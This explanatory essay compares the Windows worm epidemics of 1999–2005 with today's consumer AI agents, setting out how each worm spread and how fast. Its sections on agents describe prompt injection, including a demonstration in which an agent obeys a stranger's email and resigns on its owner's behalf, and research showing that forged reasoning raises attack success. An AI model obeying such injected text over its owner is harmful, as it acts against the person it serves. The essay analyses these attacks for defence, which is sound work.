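# What the computer worm epidemics of 1999 to 2005 predict about consumer AI agents

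## What the comparison is, and the terms it needs

Between 1999 and 2005, worms and junk email from hijacked home computers spread through millions of machines running Microsoft Windows. A worm is a program, or a piece of text, that copies itself from one victim to the next. Some worms need a person to open something, such as an email attachment, and others spread on their own. The epidemics subsided after Microsoft, internet providers and lawmakers changed the conditions that had allowed them. Since January 2026, AI agents that read mail, browse the web and act on accounts have reached millions of people. Several writers have compared the two periods, for example in *We're In the Windows 95 Era of AI Agent Security*, an essay in the newsletter Second Thoughts.

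The comparison rests on the claim that three conditions together caused the worm epidemics, and that consumer AI agents now combine the same three. Windows shipped with unsafe default settings (the settings a product uses unless its user changes them), its users had little experience of the danger, and they came online very fast. The claim could be wrong about the past, if something else was the main cause, or about the present, if agents lack one of the conditions or add a new one that matters more.

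### One home computer in 2003

Suppose a household buys a Windows XP computer in the summer of 2003 and plugs it straight into a cable modem. The internet provider assigns the machine an address, which works much like a telephone number. The address has ports, numbered entry points that each accept one kind of traffic, such as 80 for web pages and 25 for email. A beginners' guide from CERT/CC, a computer emergency centre at Carnegie Mellon University, explained why a cable modem left a computer more exposed than dial-up did. A dial-up computer connected only when it had something to send, and usually got a new address with each call. A broadband computer was always connected, at an address that rarely changed, and attackers knew which ranges of addresses belonged to home customers.

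The Blaster worm, which appeared on 11 August 2003, entered computers through port 135. According to CERT/CC (2003), an infected machine connected to that port on another computer and exploited a flaw in the Windows service behind it. The victim then fetched a file called msblast.exe from its attacker, ran it, and began scanning for more machines to infect in the same way. The owner did not have to click on anything. Bekker (2003) wrote in *Microsoft to Change Windows XP Firewall Defaults in Wake of Blaster Worm* that the only user mistake involved was leaving the system unpatched.

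A virus, strictly speaking, writes itself into another program or file and runs when somebody opens that file. People at the time used the word for nearly any malicious program. CERT/CC called Melissa a virus, although it spread by email and so was also a worm. Microsoft's notice about Blaster was titled *Virus alert about the Blaster worm and its variants*.

A patch is a vendor's correction of a software flaw, and it protects only the machines that install it. Microsoft announced the flaw and released a patch on 16 July, 26 days before the worm, and owners who installed it in that time were safe. Computers that had left the factory before then did not have the patch, and the worm might reach them while their owners were online to download it. CERT/CC passed on reports of infected machines that could not stay connected long enough to download the patch. By December, CERT/CC's *Before You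 Connect a New Computer to the Internet* gave the average time before an attacker took over an unprotected computer as minutes on some networks.

The best-known estimate of how long an unpatched PC lasted online before infection came from the Internet Storm Center, a monitoring service of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. CRN's *Unpatched PC 'Survival Time' Just 16 Minutes* reported a fall from about 40 minutes in June 2003 to 16 in August 2004. The estimate is less certain than it looks, because the center counted the probes that reached the addresses it watched, and assumed that most came from worms and that any such probe would infect an unpatched machine. In 2008 the center noted that survival times varied quite a bit with the method, though nearly everyone agreed that it was unwise to go online unpatched and hope to install the patch before a worm arrived. The large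 Windows XP update of August 2004 ran to more than 80 megabytes, which would take over three hours to download on a 56-kilobit dial-up modem, far longer than the estimated 16 minutes.

A firewall would have given the household the time it needed. A firewall is software or hardware that blocks network traffic by rule, for example by closing ports. Windows XP had included one since 2001, and according to Microsoft's *Internet Connection Firewall Feature Overview*, a checkbox and some wizards spared ordinary people the usual difficulty of configuring it. But someone still had to know that the checkbox existed. Three days after Blaster appeared, John Neiberger admitted on a network operators' mailing list to not having known that XP had a firewall. In the same thread, Weaver (2003), in *Microsoft to ship new versions with firewall enabled*, wrote that the firewall did come on by default for dial-up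 connections, but that support staff talked customers through turning it off. So Microsoft was not the only party that made the settings unsafe.

Home users also did not expect an attack. In eWeek's *Theres No Place Like Home Security* (2001), a writer who had moved from dial-up to a cable modem noticed its data light blinking when nobody was using the internet. When colleagues recommended a firewall, the writer wondered, "Who would waste time trying to break into my home computer?" The contents of the computer hardly mattered to an intruder, who could install a small program on each of many hijacked machines and later command all of them at once to flood a distant website. A group of hijacked computers under one person's remote control is called a botnet, and its controller can also use it to send spam or rent it out. The owner of a hijacked computer is seldom the final target, and so has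 little reason to notice.

### One agent that reads its owner's inbox

A consumer AI agent is an AI system that a private person lets act on their accounts, files or devices. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, sells one called Dots. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, reports that Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases, depending on which accounts the user opens to it. Like a cable modem, Dots is always on. Other agents, such as OpenClaw, run on hardware that the user manages. Security researchers call such an agent an exposed instance if outsiders can reach its control interface from the open internet, which is the same problem as the open port in 2003.

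Permissions determine what an agent may access and what it may do there. Reading the inbox and sending mail from it are separate permissions, and the owner may attach a condition to either. In an example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a dot notices that a television its owner bought has become cheaper, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the owner approves. A skill is a third-party add-on that gives an agent a new ability. It usually runs with the agent's permissions, so a skill for booking restaurants may be able to read the whole mailbox.

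OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a demonstration in which the owner asks the agent in the Atlas browser to draft an out-of-office reply. An unread message from a stranger contains instructions to send a resignation letter to the owner's chief executive. The agent finds the message while working on the task and resigns on the owner's behalf, without ever writing the out-of-office reply. OpenAI discovered this attack using an AI attacker it had trained to search for weaknesses in the agent, and then trained the agent against such attacks.

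A prompt injection is a set of instructions hidden in a page, message or file that an AI agent reads and obeys as if its user had given them. A stranger who emails such instructions to an agent needs only its owner's email address, not an open port or a programming error. If the instructions also make the agent copy them into messages that other agents will read, they are a self-replicating prompt injection, and so a worm.

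OpenAI designs its agents to ask for confirmation before consequential steps such as sending an email, which helps if the owner reads what they are confirming. The company also advises against broad instructions such as "review my emails and take whatever action is needed", though a new user could easily think that handling such instructions is the main purpose of an agent.

### Why prompt injection is possible

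A language model works on a single sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token from the ones before it. That sequence contains the developer's standing instructions, the owner's request, the emails the agent has fetched and the model's own working notes. Developers mark the source of each part and train the model to follow text marked as the user's and to treat text marked as tool output, such as a fetched email, only as information. However, the model does not reliably act according to these markers.

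*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) measures how far role markers fall short of determining whose text a model takes itself to be reading. The researchers trained classifiers, called role probes, to detect from a model's internal activity which marker surrounds a piece of text. The training passages were identical except for the marker, so the probes could learn nothing else. The researchers then took 200 real conversations and wrapped the users' words in the marker for tool output, as happens when an agent reads an email containing a stranger's command. Across four models, the probes gave these words a 76 to 88 percent probability of being user text, because the style of the words outweighed the marker. Had the marker alone determined the result, the probability would have been close to zero.

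That confusion also predicted which attacks would work. In each of 1,000 attempts, an agent had to summarise a web page containing a command to send a private file to an outsider, and the wording around the command varied. The attack succeeded in 2 percent of attempts where the probes registered the command as least like user text, and in 70 percent where they registered it as most like user text. Declaring that the following text came from the user was enough to shift the probes' reading.

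Training does help against familiar attacks. In a separate experiment by Ye and colleagues, plain hidden commands succeeded at most 2 percent of the time against all but one model. When the attackers added forged reasoning in the style of the model's own notes, the success rate rose to between 56 and 70 percent. The models in that experiment date from 2025, and Dots already run on later ones, so these percentages don't predict the failure rate of an agent on sale in December 2026. They are better evidence about the kind of failure. Training had enabled the models to recognise known attacks but not to track who was speaking.

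*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) compares this failure to the buffer overflow, in which an attacker supplies data that a computer runs as code. This is possible because conventional computers keep code and data in the same memory. Blaster exploited a buffer overflow through port 135. SQL injection is a similar flaw, in which text typed into a web form runs as a command in a database. Programmers can prevent it completely with parameterised queries, which fix the structure of the command before the visitor's text arrives.

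The same fix does not work on language models. A parser can separate commands from content in SQL because SQL has a grammar, but natural language has no grammar that makes this possible, as *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) points out. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data* proves that perfect prevention of prompt injection is impossible in models that process instructions and data in one shared representation without enforced separation. The proof leaves open how rare successful attacks could become.

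The remaining option is to use controls outside the model to limit the damage. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C recommends non-AI safeguards that constrain what the system can do. He repeats the rule that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. An agent under this rule could not resign on its owner's behalf after reading a stranger's email. It also could not do much else with the mailbox while the stranger's text was in its context, and that restriction gives vendors a reason to ship agents with looser rules.

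### What one past case can support

A history of the worm years can show how causes worked, the order of events, and the time between them. Comparisons within the period help explain the causes. Users whose internet providers blocked the ports that worms favoured reported much longer survival times on the same Windows, which suggests that open ports themselves contributed to infection and that inexperience alone was not enough to cause it. Blaster appeared 26 days after the flaw it exploited was announced. Within three days of Blaster, Microsoft decided to ship XP with the firewall fully on. The firewall had been in the product, mostly unused, for nearly two years.

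Nobody can work out from a single epidemic how often products with unsafe defaults, inexperienced users and fast adoption lead to one. That would also require counting the products that had all three and came to no great harm. Writers looking for a precedent do not search for those products, and they chose the worm years because there were epidemics then.

One case also gives only one value for each time lag, so it can't show how much the lags vary. Other technologies suggest that they vary widely. David C dates the first descriptions of SQL injection to the 1990s and the peak of attacks to around 2010, after which better defaults made them rare. Second Thoughts puts 10 to 15 years between the first personal computers going on sale and viruses becoming a serious problem.

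The three conditions arrived together, so it is hard to separate their effects from each other or from those of anything else present. Another factor that may have contributed is monoculture, a population of systems so alike that one flaw affects most of them. Blaster, for example, exploited a flaw present in four versions of Windows. Money may also have contributed, since botnets gave criminals a reason to want ordinary people's computers.

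A resemblance between the two periods is weak evidence for a forecast until someone shows that the shared feature caused harm the first time and is still present. Slow patching did cause harm in 2003, when Blaster spread through computers whose millions of separate owners had not yet installed an available patch. That delay can nearly disappear for agents that a company hosts itself. When OpenAI retrained the agent in Atlas, for example, it rolled out the new version to every user. A correction, meaning a change in defaults, network rules or law that responds to harm and then reduces it, could therefore take effect much faster than it did in 2003, if the vendor has one.

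## 1999–2003: Email worms and network worms

Before Blaster appeared in August 2003, five other worms had spread around the world on Microsoft software since March 1999. Melissa and ILOVEYOU spread when someone opened an email attachment. Code Red, Nimda and Slammer could spread without this, although Nimda could also travel by email.

### What Windows allowed

On a home computer in 1999, a program could do whatever the person who started it could do. An attachment that the owner double-clicked could read, change or delete the owner's letters and photographs, and usually the Windows system folders too. Bishop (2000), in *Analysis of the ILOVEYOU Worm*, listed write access to the system folders among the worm's requirements and noted that Windows machines typically met all of them. On Unix, a family of operating systems common in universities, an ordinary user's program could not add itself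 to the machine's startup routine, but it could still reach that user's files and address book.

Outlook, Microsoft's mail program, accepted commands from other programs. A short script could read every address list and send each person on it a message with an attachment. This helped companies automate their mailings, but Outlook treated a script that had arrived by email like one the user had written. Windows would run such a script when the user double-clicked it. CERT/CC (2000) noted that ILOVEYOU could not run if users turned off the Windows Scripting Host, the component that ran scripts, but warned that they might lose functions they wanted.

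Windows also ran network services, which are programs that wait for other computers to connect. Microsoft later admitted that it had typically shipped products with a feature switched on if a customer might possibly want it. For example, its web server, Internet Information Services (IIS), was on by default in Windows 2000, according to Howard, Pincus and Wing's *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces*. A web server has no window on the screen, so someone who used the computer only to write letters had no reason to suspect that it also answered requests from strangers.

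Michael Howard, a security manager at Microsoft, explained the danger of this policy in *Fending Off Future Attacks by Reducing Attack Surface* (February 2003). Every large program has undiscovered flaws, and an attacker can use a flaw only where the feature containing it is running. Howard did not expect patches to make up for this, because "patching simply isn't a pleasant experience for most people" and many did not know they needed to patch.

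Howard also tried to quantify the exposure. He listed 17 kinds of feature that attackers had used before, such as open ports, services with full system privileges and an enabled guest account, and weighted each from 0.1 to 1. Windows NT 4 scored 316.9, or 597.9 with the add-on pack that included IIS. Windows 2000 scored 348.9 and Windows XP 189.5, or 124.4 with its firewall on. The scores are useful only for comparing similar products and do not measure code quality, and Howard worked for Microsoft. Blaster infected both Windows 2000 and XP despite XP's lower score, because a worm needs only one running service with a flaw in it.

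US-CERT (2004), the US government's computer emergency team, warned in March 2004 that intruders were targeting homes with cable modems and DSL lines because many of their users did not install patches, run current anti-virus software or take care with attachments.

### Melissa, March 1999

On Friday 26 March 1999, people began receiving an email with the subject line "Important Message From", followed by the full name of somebody who had their address. The text read "Here is that document you asked for ... don't show anyone else ;-)". The attachment was a Word document, at first usually named list.doc, which contained references to pornographic websites.

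The document also contained a macro, a small program that Word runs to automate a task. CERT/CC (1999) described what happened when the recipient opened the file in Word 97 or Word 2000 with macros enabled:

1. The macro lowered Word's security setting, so that Word would not warn the user about macros again.
2. It looked in the registry, the database where Windows keeps its settings, for a mark showing that it had already sent itself.
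3. If it did not find the mark, it used Outlook to mail the infected document to the first 50 entries in every address book, and then set the mark. An entry could be a mailing list, in which case everyone on the list got a copy.
4. It copied itself into Normal.dot, the template on which Word bases new documents, so that whatever the user wrote from then on carried the macro too.

The last step meant that a later victim might mail out a document of their own, possibly a confidential one.

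Melissa exploited no new vulnerability that CERT/CC knew of. The US Department of Energy rated the risk of damage as low, partly because Word could warn users before running a macro. The warning did not stop the epidemic, and nobody recorded how many victims had turned it off and how many had clicked past it. The message came from someone the victim knew and claimed to answer a request they had made.

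*Information Security* (1999), testimony by Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office (GAO), reports that Melissa had reached more than 100,000 computers at more than 300 organisations by Monday 29 March, and that one site had received 32,000 copies in 45 minutes. The Los Angeles Times (1999) reported that Microsoft was among the companies hit and restricted its own email. Melissa did no reported permanent damage, but the volume of mail forced some organisations to take their mail systems offline.

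Macro viruses had existed since 1995, and there were more than 1,000 variants by 1998, according to CERT/CC (1999). The older ones mostly spread only when somebody passed on an infected file. Melissa could use Outlook to send itself immediately, and Microsoft's software was very widely used. GAO cites an estimate that the Office suite took 89 percent of the revenue in its market in 1997. GAO also relays press reports that organisations which had trained their staff and warned them of the attack fared much better than others, though press reports are weak evidence.

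### ILOVEYOU, May 2000

The next large email worm arrived on Thursday 4 May 2000. Its emails had the subject line ILOVEYOU, usually came from someone the recipient knew, and asked them to "kindly check the attached LOVELETTER coming from me". The attachment's full name was LOVE-LETTER-FOR-YOU.TXT.vbs. The .vbs ending meant it was a script that Windows would run, not a harmless plain-text (.txt) file.

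Most recipients saw the attachment LOVE-LETTER-FOR-YOU.TXT.vbs as LOVE-LETTER-FOR-YOU.TXT because, by default, Windows hid the endings of file types it recognised, as CERT/CC's *Exploitation of Hidden File Extensions* (2000) explained. Users were usually advised to look carefully before opening a file, but even a careful user would have seen what looked like a text file. ILOVEYOU was the first major attack to use this trick, and others soon copied it with names such as QuickFlick.mpg.exe.

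Bishop analyzed the script within five days. When the user double-clicked it, it saved three copies of itself and changed the registry so that two of them would run whenever the computer started. It set Internet Explorer's home page to the address of WIN-BUGSFIX.exe, a password-stealing program whose name suggested a repair. Then it emailed every address in every Outlook list once and recorded the recipients, so that on later runs it could find people the user had added since.

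The worm then searched the computer's drives, including shared drives on an office network. It overwrote other scripts and replaced JPEG pictures with copies of itself. A photograph named x.jpg became x.jpg.vbs, which Windows displayed as x.jpg, so anyone who tried to look at the picture ran the worm again. The worm also hid music files and left copies of itself under matching names. If the user had a popular chat program, the worm set it up to send copies to people in the channels the user joined.

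CERT/CC's *CERT Advisory CA-2000-04 Love Letter Worm* (2000) reported more than 300,000 affected systems by 2 p.m. US Eastern time on 4 May. The count passed 420,000 by 6 p.m. and 500,000 by the following Monday. These totals come from a few hundred sites that chose to report, and home users had little reason to contact CERT/CC.

GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2000) gives two reasons why ILOVEYOU spread faster than Melissa. ILOVEYOU struck during the working week, while Melissa had struck just before a weekend, and it emailed everyone in the address book instead of the first 50 entries. The US Veterans Health Administration received 7 million ILOVEYOU messages, compared with 750,000 during Melissa. The Department of Health and Human Services received about 3 million, and email was disrupted in parts of the department for as long as six days. A department official said that if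 a disease outbreak had occurred at the same time, the department would have been without its main means of communication.

Most anti-virus vendors could recognise the worm within 24 hours, and mail administrators blocked messages with its subject line. People then released variants with different subject lines. One variant thanked the recipient for a Mother's Day purchase of about $300 and attached a fake invoice, and another was headed "VIRUS ALERT!!!". Some agencies' filters also blocked warnings about the worm because the warnings named it.

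Bishop argued that someone could write an equally virulent worm for Macintosh or Unix, since any system that runs a program with its user's full rights has this weakness. The actual script did nothing on Unix, which had no interpreter for it. His argument weakens the case against Windows in particular, but not the case against giving programs those rights by default, because his remedy was to change that default. Anything that arrived by mail would run in a sandbox, where it could not change system files or operate other programs. The Netscape browser already did this with programs on web pages, and its users accepted the limits "easily and painlessly". The drawback was that a sandbox would also stop legitimate updates from installing themselves. Bishop was less sure how Outlook's usefulness would change if scripts lost access to its address lists.

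### Worms that needed nobody to open anything

Network worms find victims by trying IP addresses, as Blaster did through port 135. For all four worms in this table, the main flaw had been public for at least three weeks when the worm appeared.

| Worm | Flaw | Flaw known or patched | Worm appeared | Machines counted | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code Red | Buffer overflow in the IIS web server | Patch by 26 June 2001 | 12 July 2001; fast version 19 July | 359,000 in under 14 hours | Defaced web pages; crashed routers, modems and printers |
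| Nimda | An older IIS flaw, plus four other routes | Catalogued in 2000 | 18 September 2001 | 63,000 seen from one laboratory | Months of infection, also inside office networks |
| Slammer | Buffer overflow in the database SQL Server 2000 | Patch July 2002 | 25 January 2003 | At least 75,000 | Failed cash machines, cancelled flights, lost connections |
| Blaster | Buffer overflow in a Windows service on port 135 | Patch 16 July 2003 | 11 August 2003 | From about 100,000 to 8 million, by method | Home users cut off from the patch |

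The first version of Code Red barely spread because its random number generator, by mistake, always started from the same value. All copies therefore worked through the same lists of addresses and kept finding machines that had already been tried. A version with a properly random start appeared at about 10:00 UTC on 19 July 2001. Moore, Shannon and claffy report in *Code-Red* that it infected 359,000 machines before midnight UTC, with more than 2,000 new infections a minute at the peak.

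As programmed, Code Red stopped spreading at midnight and began flooding the White House website, which avoided the attack by changing its IP address. Rebooting a machine removed the worm, which was stored only in memory, but left the machine vulnerable. On 19 July the worm was scanning so heavily that many computers were infected while their owners were installing the patch.

Code Red attacked web servers, but many of the machines it infected appear to have been home and office computers. Moore and colleagues looked up the registered names of the infected addresses in early August. More than half had no name, and a further 23 percent fitted no category. Of all addresses, 12 percent had names that marked them as broadband customers and 9 percent as dial-up customers, while only 0.5 percent looked like web servers. The number of active machines also rose sharply around eight in the morning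 local time and fell in the afternoon and evening. Company web servers usually run overnight, so Moore and colleagues suspected that these were office desktops whose users did not know they were running a web server. This is the best evidence from the period that services running by default caused infections, although it relies on names and daily activity patterns rather than inspection of the machines.

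From 24 July, they also ran daily probes of 10,000 machines infected on 19 July to see how quickly people patched them. Despite heavy news coverage and a forecast that the worm would return on 1 August, the patched share grew by only about 1.5 percent a day. After the worm returned, the share rose from 32 to 64 percent. By 14 August, the patched share was 66 percent in Britain, 60 percent in the United States, 20 percent in South Korea and 13 percent in China. South Korea had been the second most infected country, with more than a tenth of all victims.

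On 4 August an unrelated worm, Code Red II, began using the same hole. It installed a back door, a hidden way in that gave anyone full control of the machine. It also tried nearby addresses most often. Half of its attempts to spread went to the same large block of addresses as the infected machine and another three eighths to a smaller block within that one, so one infection inside a company could quickly become many.

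Nimda, which appeared on 18 September, spread in at least five ways, according to *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time* (Staniford, Paxson and Weaver, 2002). It attacked an IIS flaw, used the back doors left by Code Red II, mailed itself to addresses it found on the victim's computer, copied itself into shared folders, and added code to the pages of infected web servers so that visitors caught it. Using several routes got it past firewalls, because a firewall that blocked every attack on IIS usually still let email through, and mail filters could not recognise the worm in its first hours. At the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, Nimda's connection attempts went from almost none to nearly 100 a second in half an hour. The laboratory eventually identified 63,000 machines attacking it with Nimda. That figure covers only web attacks on one site, so the worldwide total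 was probably higher.

### The growth equation

Staniford and colleagues fitted the spread of Code Red with an equation that biologists use for epidemics. Let *a* be the infected share of all vulnerable machines, and *K* the number of victims that one infected machine finds per hour at the start, when almost every vulnerable machine is still healthy. As the epidemic advances, a growing share of the vulnerable machines that the worm hits already have it, so each copy infects only K(1−a) new ones per hour. With a share *a* doing the infecting, the total grows at the rate

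da/dt = K·a(1−a)

The solution is an S-shaped curve, a = e^(K(t−T)) / (1 + e^(K(t−T))), where T is the time when half of the vulnerable machines are infected. Well before T, growth is exponential, and the number of infected machines doubles every 0.69/K hours (0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2). Well after T, the curve flattens because few vulnerable machines are left to infect. The equation assumes that targets are random, that every infected machine scans at the same speed, and that nobody patches or disconnects machines during the outbreak.

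K is roughly the number of addresses a copy tries per hour times the share of all addresses that are vulnerable. Code Red tried about 11 addresses a second, or 40,000 an hour. The internet had about 4.3 billion addresses, so with 359,000 vulnerable machines, about one attempt in 12,000 would succeed, giving 3.3 victims an hour. Staniford and colleagues' fit to the real outbreak gave 1.8, which is reasonably close for such a crude calculation. Monoculture raises K because if twice as many machines share a flaw, K doubles, and the worm infects twice as many machines in about half the time.

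Code Red's doubling time is usually given as 37 minutes. Growing from one infected machine to 359,000 takes about 18.5 doublings, or about 11 hours at that rate, which fits within the 14 hours observed.

But a doubling time of 37 minutes does not agree with the fitted K. At 1.8 victims an hour, the number of infections doubles every 23 minutes, and 18.5 doublings take about 7 hours. The timing of the outbreak favours 7 hours over the 11 that 37-minute doublings would take. The fitted curve reaches its halfway point just before 17:00 UTC on 19 July. Counting back 7 hours gives a start shortly before 10:00, when Moore and colleagues saw the fast version appear, while counting back 11 hours gives a start before 06:00. The 37 minutes is closer to 1/K, the time in which the number of infected machines grows 2.7-fold, so it may have come from using the wrong formula.

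When Code Red returned on 1 August, the fitted K had fallen to about 0.7. The code was the same, so the pool of vulnerable machines must have shrunk to a little under 40 percent of its former size. That is a larger drop than the survey of patching suggests, possibly because some unpatched machines were offline or behind new filters.

### Slammer, January 2003

Slammer appeared shortly before 05:30 UTC on Saturday 25 January 2003. It infected computers running the database SQL Server 2000 or its desktop version, for which Microsoft had released a patch the previous July. Almost everything unusual about the worm resulted from its small size. The whole program was 376 bytes, about the length of a short paragraph, and fitted into a single packet, the unit in which computers send data across the internet.

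Code Red had to open a connection to each address before it could send itself. It waited for an answer each time, and if no computer existed at the address, it waited until the attempt timed out. Its hundred parallel threads spent most of their time waiting. Slammer attacked a service that accepted packets without a prior connection, so it could send itself to one address after another without waiting for answers. An infected machine scanned as fast as its internet line allowed. *Slammer Worm Dissection* (Moore, Paxson, Savage et al., 2003) puts the average early in the outbreak at about 4,000 attempts a second per machine, and the highest observed rate at 26,000.

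In a first analysis, *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, Moore, Paxson and colleagues gave an initial doubling time of 8.5 seconds. At that speed, the roughly 16 doublings from one machine to 75,000 would take 2.3 minutes. Here too the published doubling time seems too long for the fitted K, which the analysis gives as 7 victims a minute. At that rate the worm would double every 6 seconds and complete 16 doublings in about 1.6 minutes. The 8.5 seconds is close to 1/K, or one seventh of a minute. By the equation, Slammer should have infected 90 percent of its victims within two minutes.

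Slammer needed longer than predicted because it ran out of network capacity. Its scanning followed the predicted curve closely at first, then abruptly levelled off after about three minutes, when all copies together were making 55 million attempts a second. If each of 75,000 machines had kept up 4,000 attempts a second, the total would have been 300 million. Lines and routers could not carry that much traffic, so new infections mostly competed with old ones for the same capacity, and the average machine managed only about 700 attempts a second. The equation assumes a constant K, but Slammer's own traffic reduced K.

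Researchers inferred the figure of 90 percent within 10 minutes from this levelled-off scanning rate, because their instruments could not tell exactly when each machine caught the worm. The worm probably reached 90 percent sooner, since random attempts at 55 million a second would reach that share of all addresses in about three minutes. *Slammer Worm Dissection* also reports that most of the infections it recorded happened within the first few minutes. Network operators began blocking the worm's port within an hour, long after it had reached almost every vulnerable machine.

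Slammer did its harm through congestion and contained no instructions to damage anything. The congestion was often at the infected site itself, where one or two machines could fill the shared connection. Emergency dispatchers in Bellevue, Washington, lost their data-entry terminals, some of Bank of America's cash machines failed, and airlines cancelled flights. The worm spread too fast for anyone to patch or disconnect machines once it had started, but the 75,000 machines it infected were vulnerable because their owners had not installed a patch that had been available for about six months.

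### Blaster, August 2003

Slammer needed a database program, but Blaster attacked a service that was part of Windows, so it reached ordinary homes. The danger also grew during the 26 days between the patch and the worm. On 26 July, ten days after Microsoft announced the flaw, a security researcher published a working program that exploited it. For the remaining 16 days, a worm's author needed only to add a way of spreading, and whoever wrote Blaster copied code directly from the published program.

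Blaster spread more slowly than Slammer, at first doubling about every nine minutes. The day after the outbreak, Fisher (2003) reported in *Blaster Worm on the Move* that CERT/CC put the number of infected machines in the hundreds of thousands, and that many belonged to home users who might not know they were infected. CERT/CC advised people with too little bandwidth to download the patch to disconnect the computer from the network, stop the worm in the Task Manager, disable the vulnerable Windows component, reconnect and then download the patch. These steps were difficult for home users with little technical knowledge, and on some Windows 2000 machines, disabling the component did not work because of another bug.

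Blaster was also meant to flood the website that distributed Windows patches. Paxson (2005), in *Addressing the Threat of Internet Worms*, counted the attempt among the period's botched payloads. He thought worm writers had so far been "in it for kicks", and worried about what would happen once worms became profitable.

### Counting infections from empty addresses

Most of these numbers come from researchers who monitored network telescopes, which are large blocks of internet addresses with no computers assigned to them, such as an unused block owned by a university. Nobody has a legitimate reason to contact these addresses, so any traffic they receive comes from a misconfigured machine, a side effect of somebody else's attack, or a program trying addresses blindly.

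The largest monitored blocks covered one address in 256. A machine infected with Code Red tried 11 addresses a second on average, so it would hit such a block within about 23 seconds. Lawrence Berkeley's block covered only one address in 32,768, and the same machine would take around 50 minutes to reach it. Moore and colleagues counted a machine as infected by Code Red only after it had tried two different addresses, to exclude stray traffic.

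The method counts addresses, which do not match computers one to one. Many internet providers gave a customer a new address at each connection, so one machine could be counted several times. Between 2 and 16 August 2001, 2 million addresses transmitted Code Red, but at most 143,000 did so in any ten minutes. The method could also undercount, because a whole office could share a single public address. Moore and colleagues therefore advised against using address counts for periods longer than 24 hours. By that standard, their one-day count of 359,000 is fairly reliable, but the 2 million is not.

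A telescope also detects only worms that choose addresses more or less at random. Melissa and ILOVEYOU spread to email addresses in victims' address books and never contacted the unused IP addresses that a telescope monitors, so the only records of their spread are victims' reports. Slammer's random number generator contained two mistakes that made many copies skip the researchers' address blocks, so the count of 75,000 infected machines is a minimum. Blaster scanned addresses in order from a starting point, so a copy might take a long time to reach a telescope.

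This may partly explain why estimates of Blaster differ so much. University of Michigan researchers, who watched one of the largest empty blocks, saw 106,000 addresses in the worst 24 hours. DShield, which pools firewall logs from tens of thousands of places, recorded 208,000 at most. Microsoft released a removal tool in January 2004 and reported that it had helped to clean 8 million computers that month. Neither the empty block nor the firewall logs had registered any attempts from nearly 95 percent of the networks on the internet, and the Michigan researchers could not say whether those networks had filtered the worm, had not been infected, or had been out of view. Microsoft's figure, the only one of the three that comes from the infected machines themselves, is about 75 times the lowest.

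The Michigan group also followed Blaster after the news coverage ended. The number of active machines began to fall within eight hours of the outbreak, halved every 12 hours for about four days, and then stopped falling. In August and September 2004, a year after the patch, the group still saw more than 200,000 addresses in total spreading the worm, with up to 4,100 on a single day. Because a machine's address can change, they counted small blocks of neighbouring addresses instead and found infections in about 90,000 of them.

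The removal tool made almost no difference to what the researchers observed, although millions of people had downloaded it. They concluded that the remaining infections belonged to people who did not know or did not care that their machines had the worm. They also found that 73 percent of the address groups infected in 2004 had not appeared in the original outbreak. Some of these must have been the same computers on new connections, but the researchers concluded that the worm was also infecting new machines as owners cleaned or retired the old ones. A year after the patch, people were still connecting computers with vulnerable copies of Windows to the internet.

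## 2003–2005: Infected home computers become a business

Criminals had been making money from hijacked home computers for about two years when Paxson worried in 2005 about what would happen once worms became profitable. Most of the money came from spam. In 2004, Paul Wood, an analyst at the email-filtering company MessageLabs, found "little or no profit" in simply distributing viruses, whereas spam brought in an income, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. The Independent's *Hackers will settle your scores online (prices start at £50)* listed what criminals charged in those years: up to £50 to send a million emails, about £200 for a program that forced browsers to show a pornography site, and £8,000 to £12,000 for a full attack on a website.

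### Why a home computer suited a spammer

Before spammers needed home computers, they could use open relays, the many mail servers that passed on messages for anybody who connected. A spammer could give a relay one message and a long list of recipients, and the mail would appear to come from the relay. Administrators responded with block lists, shared lists of addresses that had sent spam, so that other servers could refuse their mail. Klein (2006), in *A Forensic Analysis of a Distributed Two-Stage Web-Based Spam Attack*, credits these lists and the education of administrators with leaving relatively few open relays.

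Spammers also used open proxies. A proxy forwards traffic for other computers, for example so that several PCs in a house can share one connection, and an open proxy is a badly configured one that does this for strangers too. In December 2002, a cable company employee complained on a security mailing list that lots of customers had open proxies and that spammers used them regularly, a complaint that security researcher Joe Stewart quoted in his reply, *Spam via proxy*. By August 2003, St Sauver was asking network engineers in *The Open Proxy Problem* whether they should worry about half a million easily exploited machines.

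The supply of open proxies depended on owners making mistakes, but a spammer with a malicious program could put a proxy on any machine it infected. *Spam Zombies And Inbound Flows To Compromised Customer Systems* (St Sauver, 2005) gives three advantages of sending spam through other people's PCs. The mail was hard to trace to the spammer, so complaints went to the victim's internet provider. Spreading a mailing over many addresses kept the volume from each one too low to attract providers' attention. A fresh home address was also not yet on any block list.

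Hijacked home computers did not stay off block lists for long. *Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008) tracked 40,864 hijacked machines in the Storm botnet and found 81 percent of them on one block list at some point. Most of those were already listed when the researchers first saw them receive spam to send, and the rest were listed a median of an hour and a half later. St Sauver compared hijacked PCs to cut-up chicken left on a kitchen counter, because spammers soon lost them when owners cleaned them, providers disconnected them or rival gangs stole them.

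Spammers therefore needed a steady supply of new machines, and St Sauver estimated how many. He assumed 200 active spammers who sent 80 percent of their mail through hijacked PCs, each wanting between 10 and 1,000 fresh ones a day:

0.8 × 200 × 10 × 365 = 584,000 a year
0.8 × 200 × 1,000 × 365 = 58,400,000 a year

The upper figure is over a third of the 152 million PCs that manufacturers shipped in 2003. The range is too wide to be an estimate of actual infections, but even the lower figure would mean more infections in a year than Code Red caused in a day.

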